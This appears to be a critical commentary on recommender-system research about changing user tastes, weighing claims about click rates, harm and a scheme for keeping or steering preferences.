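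If tastes were fixed, recommending the items with the highest scores would both maximize clicks and minimize harm (Theorem 1), because every click is one less search elsewhere. When tastes change, that policy is not always best. The natural fix can perform arbitrarily badly (Theorem 3). It alternates between choosing the best items for the current profile and recalculating the profile, and at each step it picks the same items no matter how heavily the designer weighs harm.

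Chee and colleagues instead adjust the recommendations gradually, accounting for how each adjustment would change the user's long-run profile. They tested this on simulated users whose starting profiles came from film ratings, counting films with severe parental warnings as harmful. For science fiction, the click rate was 81%, compared with 75% for a recommender that assumed fixed tastes, and the chance of a harmful choice was 3.7% instead of 5.4%. Part of the gain comes from making users like the recommended films more, so a recommender that kept tastes at their starting point would not achieve that part.

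The paper's guarantee of a unique long-run profile (Theorem 2) applies very narrowly. With the parameters used in the experiments, its condition requires every affinity between the inherent profile and an item to be below 0.0005, which describes a user with practically no preferences. Contrary to what Chee and colleagues argue, rescaling the vectors can't always satisfy the condition, because the condition limits the product of the two vectors' lengths and their rescaling doesn't change that product. The simulations don't depend on the theorem, but they can't establish a general guarantee.

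The case for wanting tastes to change is clearest when the content is harmful, but people may also want to change harmless tastes. Someone who opens a music app knowing only chart hits may hope to learn to enjoy jazz, and a student may want to become interested in a subject that bores them now. Under the stationary objective, both changes are failures. The objective also uses whatever the user liked when measurement began as its baseline, even if another platform had produced those tastes the week before.

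The randomized scheme also resists changes that the recommender didn't cause. Suppose a conversation or a book moves the user in the two-item example 20° to the right. With η = 0.1, the scheme undoes half of that change, on average, within about 15 items. This is why Krueger and colleagues were wary of incentives to preserve preferences. Showing items at the user's current position would avoid the problem, but would also preserve any drift that the recommender's mistakes had caused.

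Dean and Morgenstern recommend their objective for settings where manipulating preferences is unacceptable, and they suggest extending the model to tastes that change on their own. The optimal-control paper measures deviation from the preferences users would have without the recommender. This measure allows for the influence of friends, but it still penalizes anything users learn from recommended content.

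Another possibility is to let users choose the target, since the scheme works for any v that satisfies Proposition 8, whether or not it equals the initial preference p(0). But the platform could also choose the target, and so use a scheme meant to keep preferences unchanged to move them more precisely than it could by repeating single items. Repeating an item can bring a user only to that item or its opposite, whereas randomization can bring them to any point between two items less than 90° apart and hold them there.
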